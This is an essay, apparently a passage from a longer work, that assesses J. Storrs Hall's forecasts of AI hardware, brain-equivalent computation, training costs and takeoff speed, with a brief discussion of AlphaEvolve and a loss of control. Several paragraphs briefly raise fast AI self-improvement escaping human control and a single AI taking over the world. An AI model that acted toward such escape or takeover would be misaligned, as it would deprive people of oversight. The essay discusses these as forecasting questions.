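Comparisons of the three men often mix dates for hardware with dates for working AI. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, for example, Moravec expected a supercomputer to have the power of a human mind by 2010, but the *Timeline of AI timelines* lists that date alongside predictions of machines that can do any human's work. Kurzweil's best-known date, 2045, is for something far beyond human level. *The Singularity Is Far*, a review of his 2005 book, describes it as roughly when technology will let people transcend biology and upload their brains to computers.

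| Forecaster | Date | What it is a date of |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1988) | 2010 | Hardware: a supercomputer with the power of a human mind |
| Moravec (1998) | 2020s | Hardware: the same power in cheap machines |
| Moravec, in Scientific American | By 2050 | Working AI: robot brains begin to rival human intelligence |
| Kurzweil (2001) | 2023 | Hardware: $1,000 buys the power of one human brain |
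| Kurzweil (2005) | 2029 | Working AI: a computer passes the Turing test |
| Kurzweil (2005) | 2045 | The Singularity |
| Hall (2007) | About 2020 | Hardware: $1,000 buys a Moravec-level machine |
| Hall (2007) | Late 2020s | Hardware: $1,000 buys a Kurzweil-level machine |
| Hall (2011) | 2026 | Hardware: $1,000 buys 100 teraops |
| Hall (2011) | Early 2020s to about 2040 | Working AI: productive AI scientists and other professionals (inferred from his sequence) |

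Estimates of the computing power AI requires differ by a factor of several hundred, but the dates when cheap machines would have that power all fall within about ten years of one another. At Hall's exponential rate, computing power grows 300-fold in ten years. The dates for working AI are less certain, because they also depend on software. Armstrong and Sotala criticise forecasters who predict AI for the year when computers match some property of the brain. They argue that such a forecast is valid only if the forecaster has shown that AI needs no new insights, but Hall had said in 2006 that it needed breakthroughs.

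Armstrong and Sotala also found that 21 of 62 expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, that non-experts favoured the same interval, and that failed past predictions looked much the same. Hall's range for AI professionals, roughly 10 to 30 years from 2011, includes that whole interval. His expertise alone is therefore little reason to trust the range, though it could still be right.

### From human level to hyperhuman

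Hall expected a human-level AI to become far more than human just by running on newer computers. In his paper on self-improvement, he calculated that after ten years of Moore's law, the same software on hardware of the same cost would work a thousand times as fast as a person. It could take a college course in ten minutes, write a well-researched book in two or three hours, and produce a human's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. These times fit a thousandfold speed-up, since a thousand times two weeks is about 38 years. Hall also claimed that it could read an average book in one second, which doesn't fit, because a person would have to read the book in 17 minutes.

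A machine working a thousand times as fast as a person does a thousand person-years of work in a year, which fits Hall's comparison of an epihuman AI to a thousand very bright people on one project. At his more usual rate of 2.5 points a decade, a thousandfold speed-up would take twelve years instead of ten. But speed alone would not make the machine very bright. Hall asked whether a faster AI with an IQ of 100 would just "get a lot of work done", while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially. An AI would therefore have to get near the top of the human range of intelligence before extra speed made it epihuman in his sense.

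Connecting a thousand epihuman AIs gives a hyperhuman one. Hall described the same arrangement in the paper in Dowe, with a thousand AIs joined by suitable networks, each running a thousand times faster than a biological human. He thought it would be hard not to see this as a hyperhuman intellect, but that in principle people could have understood anything it could, "given enough centuries."

Hall's articles and blog posts, the 2011 paper, and the passage on computing power that he reprinted from *Beyond AI* give no date for hyperhuman AI. The rest of the book may give one, since the contents listed by the bookseller TextbookRush include a chapter called "When", which ends with sections on "Business as Usual" and "Breakthrough".

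Hall's rates imply a date for hyperhuman AI between 2032 and 2050. A hyperhuman AI needs a million times the power of a human-level one, or six more points, which takes 24 years at 2.5 points a decade. The hardware would cost $1,000 in 2044, counting from a $1,000 Moravec-level machine in 2020, or in 2050, counting from his 2011 forecast for 2026. A buyer with $1 million could have it twelve years sooner, in 2032 or 2038. These dates are for hardware, and they assume that the software for human-level AI exists in time and that a thousand times the computing power does a thousand times the work.

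### Why Hall expected a slow takeoff

Other writers thought AI could move beyond human level much faster. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge and Bostrom both worried that an AI might improve itself too quickly for people to guide or control it. Hall, however, saw several reasons for "a lack of alarm".

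In 2007, only about ten supercomputers could run a human-level AI, and all of them were in use for other work. This scarcity would slow a takeoff only if AI arrived soon, because by Hall's own figures a $30 million Blue Gene would cost $30,000 after twelve years of Moore's law. If the software took decades to develop, its makers could run thousands of copies as soon as it worked.

The software was also immature. Automatic programming, in which programs write other programs, was one of the least developed parts of AI. Hall predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers." Scientists would need time to develop a theory of mind, and engineers would need more time to turn it into working code.

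Hall argued that unlimited self-improvement takes a community. He estimated that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, a level that roughly 1% of people reach, so AIs would have to climb well above the human average before they could do research. Even then, a single AI might get stuck in its own way of thinking. Science avoids this because scientists have different biases, and eventually someone's bias fits the problem, as Alfred Wegener's did when he proposed continental drift against geological orthodoxy. In 2011 Hall added the example of Aboriginal Tasmania, an isolated society that lost technologies, he argued, because it was too small to sustain them. He concluded that the threshold for self-improvement was closer to the level of the computer science community than to that of a single human, and possibly higher than the community's.

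Hall's community might form quickly, though. Solomonoff had pointed out that the first very intelligent machine would be expensive to train but the next would be cheap, because its owners could copy the first one's memory. Hall accepted in 2011 that people could readily copy a working AI to create whole research communities. His argument then depends on whether the copies would think differently enough to correct one another. Identical copies would share biases, but their makers could train them on different material.

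Solomonoff had also described a fast takeoff mathematically. In his model, *c* is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with today's human community counted as 1. *x* is the computing power a dollar buys, and *R* is the rate of spending on AI researchers:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation describes how spending adds artificial researchers, and the second describes how researchers make computers cheaper. Solomonoff set *A* so that the human community alone would double *x* every four years. More researchers shorten the doubling time, which makes further researchers cheaper still, and *c* becomes infinite at a finite date. If a year's spending at initial prices buys capacity equal to a tenth of the human community's, this happens after about eleven years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would stop holding, most likely because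 computers would stop getting cheaper.

Hall thought the model would fail sooner. Making chips also involves building factories and transporting raw materials, and any of these steps could become a bottleneck if the others accelerated. He cited as evidence the American semiconductor industry, which had used computers to help design better ones for years. Its annual output had stayed near $75 billion, it reinvested 28% of that in research and equipment, and the computing power a dollar bought had grown slightly faster than exponentially. On Hall's curve, that power would not double every year until about 2069. Better design tools had not produced runaway growth, but people still ran the industry, so this is weaker evidence about what would happen once AIs did the research themselves.

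The blogger Peter (2007), in *Beyond AI*, a review of the book, reported that Hall dismissed as "ludicrous" the idea of a single AI taking over the world by its own efforts. Peter agreed that some people imagined an improbably fast takeoff, but thought Hall had dismissed the danger too easily. Peter argued that if some AIs improved faster than others for long enough, the gap between them could become very large even in a moderately fast takeoff. Peter compared this to the situation of the Neanderthals, who had little opportunity to adapt while humans accumulated knowledge.

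## How well have Hall's estimates held up?

Hall's hardware forecasts have held up well. About $1,000 bought Moravec's level of computing power in 2020, as Hall had forecast, and his 2011 forecast for 2026 was right to within a factor of two. His forecasts of what AI could do have a mixed record. He expected AI truck drivers before AI programmers, but the programmers came first. His figures also leave out training, which takes far more computation than he allowed for.

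### The $1,000 Moravec-level machine

By 2009 Hall thought this machine was arriving early. He hadn't accounted for graphics processors, video-game chips that do thousands of calculations at once and that programmers had learned to use for other work. In the Foresight Institute post, he wrote that these chips offered "a couple of teraflops" for roughly $500, which put a Moravec-level machine "within reach of a hobbyist." A teraflop is a trillion floating-point arithmetic operations a second.

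At two teraflops a card, Moravec's 32 teraops takes 16 cards, or $8,000 not counting the computers to hold them. A keen hobbyist could have afforded that, but it was eight times the forecast price. At Hall's rate of growth, the price would have fallen to $1,000 by about 2013.

It took until September 2020, when Nvidia's RTX 3080 went on sale at a list price of $699. The card performs 29.8 trillion operations a second, a rating of 13.5. That speed is for operations on 32-bit numbers, and Hall's 2009 figure almost certainly was too. Nvidia's cards had already passed the mark in 2018 for operations on 16-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for most neural networks.

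Hall therefore got the date right despite overestimating the growth rate. On his 2009 prices, $1,000 bought about 4 teraops, a rating of 12.6. At the RTX 3080's price, it bought about 43 teraops, a rating of 13.6. The rating rose one point in eleven years, whereas he expected 2.5 points in ten. Graphics chips had put the hardware ahead of schedule, but slow growth afterwards erased the lead. Growth in supercomputer performance also slowed. Hall rated a $30 million Blue Gene at a little over 14 in 2007. Joseph Carlsmith, in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), put Japan's Fugaku at about 4 × 10^17 operations a second for roughly $1 billion. Between the two machines, performance per dollar rose by about 1.6 points a decade.

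Kurzweil's level, which Hall expected in the late 2020s, is still some way off. How far depends on the kind of arithmetic. Nvidia's RTX 5080, launched in January 2025 at $999, has these peak speeds:

| Size of number | Teraops | Rating | Factor still needed to reach 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 56 | 13.75 | 180 |
| 16-bit | 113 | 14.05 | 90 |
| 4-bit | 900 | 14.95 | 11 |

Hall never said how precise his operations had to be. If they are 32-bit, his date will almost certainly prove wrong. If they are 4-bit, which is precise enough for some neural networks, the elevenfold gain needed would take four years at his rate, and he could still be about right. His 2011 forecast of 100 teraops for $1,000 in 2026 falls between the table's first two rows, which is very good for a forecast made 15 years ahead.

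These are peak speeds, which overstate the chips' performance in practice. Nvidia counts a multiplication and an addition done in one step as two operations, and assumes every part of the chip is busy. The cards are also short of memory. Moravec's rule of thumb, one byte for each instruction per second, would give a machine rated 13.5 about 32 terabytes. The RTX 3080 has 10 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 as much.

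### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and asked how much computing power would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. He thought 10^15 operations a second was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10%. He added that he was not a neuroscientist and that the science was far from settled.

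His main method resembles Hall's neuron count. He assumed that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and that its neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. He allowed 1 to 100 operations for each signal, and a similar amount of computation for determining when neurons fire, and reached a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

Hall started from 100 firings a second and subtracted one point, a factor of ten, because the brain is not always busy. On Carlsmith's firing rates he should have subtracted two or three, which would have lowered his neuron-based estimate from 16 to 14 or 15. But Hall also allowed only one operation per signal. If a signal takes 100 operations, the estimate goes back up to 16 or 17.

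The Moravec level of 13.5, Hall's own best guess, is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range and about 30 times lower than his central figure. Carlsmith was estimating what would be enough, while Hall wanted to know what an efficient program would need, so the gap doesn't show that Hall was wrong. Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks would be enough to build a bridge, but a better design might use far fewer. He also thought the arguments that less than his range would be enough were more compelling than the arguments that more would be needed.

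Evidence from the retina, Moravec's starting point, is less favorable to Hall's estimates. Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion. Open Philanthropy points out that it also anticipates motion, adapts to different lighting and signals when something expected fails to appear. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the retina's output put the retina alone at 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaled up to the whole brain, these estimates become 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith treated this as only weak evidence that his own range was too low, because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

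AI systems now offer a more direct check. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token, a word or part of a word. Each token takes about 7 × 10^10 operations, so writing 100 tokens a second, much faster than anyone types, needs about 7 teraops, a rating of 12.9. The model could write working programs, but it had no body to control and was not human-level at everything. The comparison is therefore loose, but it supports Hall's view that efficient software can do a lot of intellectual work at or below Moravec's level.

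### The computation spent on training

All these figures are for running a mind that already exists. Somebody also has to create it, and AI companies now do this by training, which Carlsmith describes as a way to turn computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. Training requires running the system a great many times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games of Go, which would take a person 80 years at 170 games a day.

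Hall thought about teaching in terms of human labour. In his 2007 paper Hall took up Alan Turing's proposal to program a "child machine" and educate it to adulthood, and reckoned that this would take some fraction of an adult's time for 20 years. On that model, the computation is whatever the machine uses while it grows up. For a machine at Moravec's level:

20 years ≈ 6.3 × 10^8 seconds

6.3 × 10^8 × 10^13.5 ≈ 2 × 10^22 operations

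OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which Brown and colleagues described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, about 16 times as many as a childhood. The training run for xAI's Grok 4 was the largest known when the model was released in July 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated that it took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 25,000 times as many as a childhood. A single machine at Moravec's level would have needed 300 years to train GPT-3 and half a million years to train Grok 4.

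The comparison is a little unfair to the computers, since a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Even so, it shows why cheap hardware was not enough. Moravec had at least imagined a factory computer 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's. It could have trained GPT-3 ten times in a year, but would have needed more than a century to train Grok 4. Hall was still thinking about hobbyists in 2022, when he told the podcaster Eric Jorgenson, in *The Next Industrial Revolution w/ J. Storrs Hall*, that a computer costing about $5,000 was enough for "real serious AI experimentation". Such a computer is enough to run models and do small experiments, but not to train the strongest models.

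### Can a hardware date tell us when AI will arrive?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in 2021 that computing power alone can't predict when AI will arrive. He said the date also depends on how much researchers know about building minds and how much computing power it takes to build one at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the available computing power from a graph, but he thought they knew too little about either of the other two factors to make a reliable forecast. He also pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts, because computers use energy so differently from brains. He thought forecasts based on the brain's operations had the same flaw, since computers use operations differently too.

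Yudkowsky's main example was Moravec, whom he read as predicting strong AI for about 2010. Other writers replied that Moravec had given dates only for the hardware. His 1988 book forecast a 10-teraops supercomputer in 2010 and the same computing power for $1,000 by 2030. He assumed researchers would need cheap hardware before the main work could start. The 2030 date was too cautious, since Nvidia sold an 11-teraflop card for $699 in 2017.

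The same reply defends Hall's dates for "cheap human-level computation", but not everything he did with them, because he wrote in *Beyond AI* that the three HEPPs would help him to estimate "when we should expect AI". He acknowledged in the same passage that nobody yet had working algorithms for general intelligence.

By 2022 Hall gave software less credit. He told Jorgenson that AI had improved over the decades "simply purely because computers got faster and faster and had more memory", and that he had moved from AI into computer architecture because he had decided AI needed faster machines more than cleverer algorithms. Yudkowsky's objection applies fully to this view. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was a new algorithm when Google researchers published it in 2017. But Hall was at least half right, because much of the transformer's value came from how well it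 used additional computing power.

GPT-3 and the $1,000 Moravec-level machine appeared within months of each other. This timing is weak evidence for brain-based forecasts, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a supercomputer and the price of a desktop machine had little effect on its development.

Armstrong and Sotala offer a better explanation of Hall's record. They distinguish "grind", progress that comes from a lot of work and money, from "insight", which needs new ideas. Hall's hardware dates were forecasts of grind, while his dates for learning machines depended on insight. People predict grind fairly well, and Armstrong and Sotala give Moore's law as an extreme example. Insight is much harder to time, and AI experts get almost no feedback on their guesses. In the 95 timeline predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected, experts often differed by fifty years. The predictions did not show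 that forecasters expect AI just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

### Reading came before imitation

Hall's forecast that no AI would be able to "educate itself by reading Wikipedia" by 2020 narrowly failed, though under a strict interpretation it arguably held. GPT-3's training text included all of English Wikipedia, along with books and a large part of the web, and the model could answer questions about what it had read. But people chose the text and ran the training, and the model learned nothing permanent afterwards, so a strict judge could say that it did not educate *itself*. Hall's less specific 2011 forecast, that a program might well learn from the whole body of human-readable information within the decade, clearly succeeded.

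He also gave at least a 50% chance to AIs that could learn something from imitation and careful verbal coaching. GPT-3 could do this with text. Given an instruction and a few worked examples, it could often do a new task of the same kind, at least until the conversation ended.

Hall got the order wrong, since he expected AI to imitate before it could learn from an encyclopedia. In the Foresight Institute post with these forecasts, he called concept formation and model building "a quantum step harder" than adjusting parameters within a fixed scheme of concepts. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only by adjusting its 175 billion parameters, and the model's ability to follow examples came from that training on text.

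### Robots, truck drivers and programmers

In the Foresight Institute post on how close AI was, Hall allowed ten years for usable robots. That proved about right for at least one kind of robot, because Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. It is too early to judge his date for skilful robots, about 2030. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, which is close to the sweeping task Hall had set. The robots were slow and made mistakes, so in Hall's terms they were usable but not yet skilful.

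His prediction that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers" has held up less well. In 2021 OpenAI's Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on code, could write short programs from plain English descriptions, and by 2025 coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code could find and fix faults across a large program. Driverless trucks have taken longer. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. The prediction looks better if taxis count, since Waymo's taxis were driving themselves around Phoenix before Codex appeared.

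In his 2007 paper, Hall thought it likely that a properly structured AI would be a better programmer than a person of otherwise similar ability. But he wrongly predicted the opposite for early AIs, because automatic programming was then so poorly developed. One reason, which a footnote credits to the computer scientist Lou Steinberg, is that a machine needs arbitrary knowledge of the real world to turn a simple description of a program into code. Language models got that knowledge from text, which removed the main obstacle to automatic programming but did much less for machines that have to steer a truck through traffic.

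### A slow takeoff

The early arrival of AI programmers also weakens Hall's case for a slow takeoff, which rested partly on the immaturity of automatic programming. Two of his other reasons no longer hold either. He thought only about ten supercomputers could run a human-level AI, but companies now run thousands of copies of their models at once. He also expected engineers to wait for a scientific theory of mind, but they have built these models without one.

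His remaining argument was that self-improvement needs a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, but a much narrower system has already made a start. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests pick out the ones that work. It sped up one of the calculations used in training Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini, so the model helped improve its own training without being able to do all of a researcher's job. Self-improvement therefore seems to increase gradually as AIs become more capable, rather than begin at the level Hall specified.

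The example also fits part of Hall's argument. People chose the problems, and AlphaEvolve could work only on those where a program can score the answers. Hall thought the kind of work that involves deciding what is worth investigating would need an AI well above the human average. A saving of 1% is far from runaway feedback, though it shows that the feedback can begin before a community of AI scientists exists.

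Hall foresaw that investment would speed up AI development. He told Jorgenson that his earlier book on AI had predicted the boom. Researchers would keep working until something succeeded unexpectedly well, investors would notice, and their money would start a "self-accelerating process". He dated the turning point to Google Translate's overnight switch to neural networks. That happened in 2016, at the end of the ten years he had allowed in 2006 for a breakthrough in machine learning. He thought AI had come closer than any other technology to following the path people expected in the 1960s. Asked whether the risks of general AI now concerned him, he said, "I don't think so." The undated show notes for another interview, El Podcast's *E64*, credit him with saying that "the real danger isn't AI" but that people will build the future and then spoil it.
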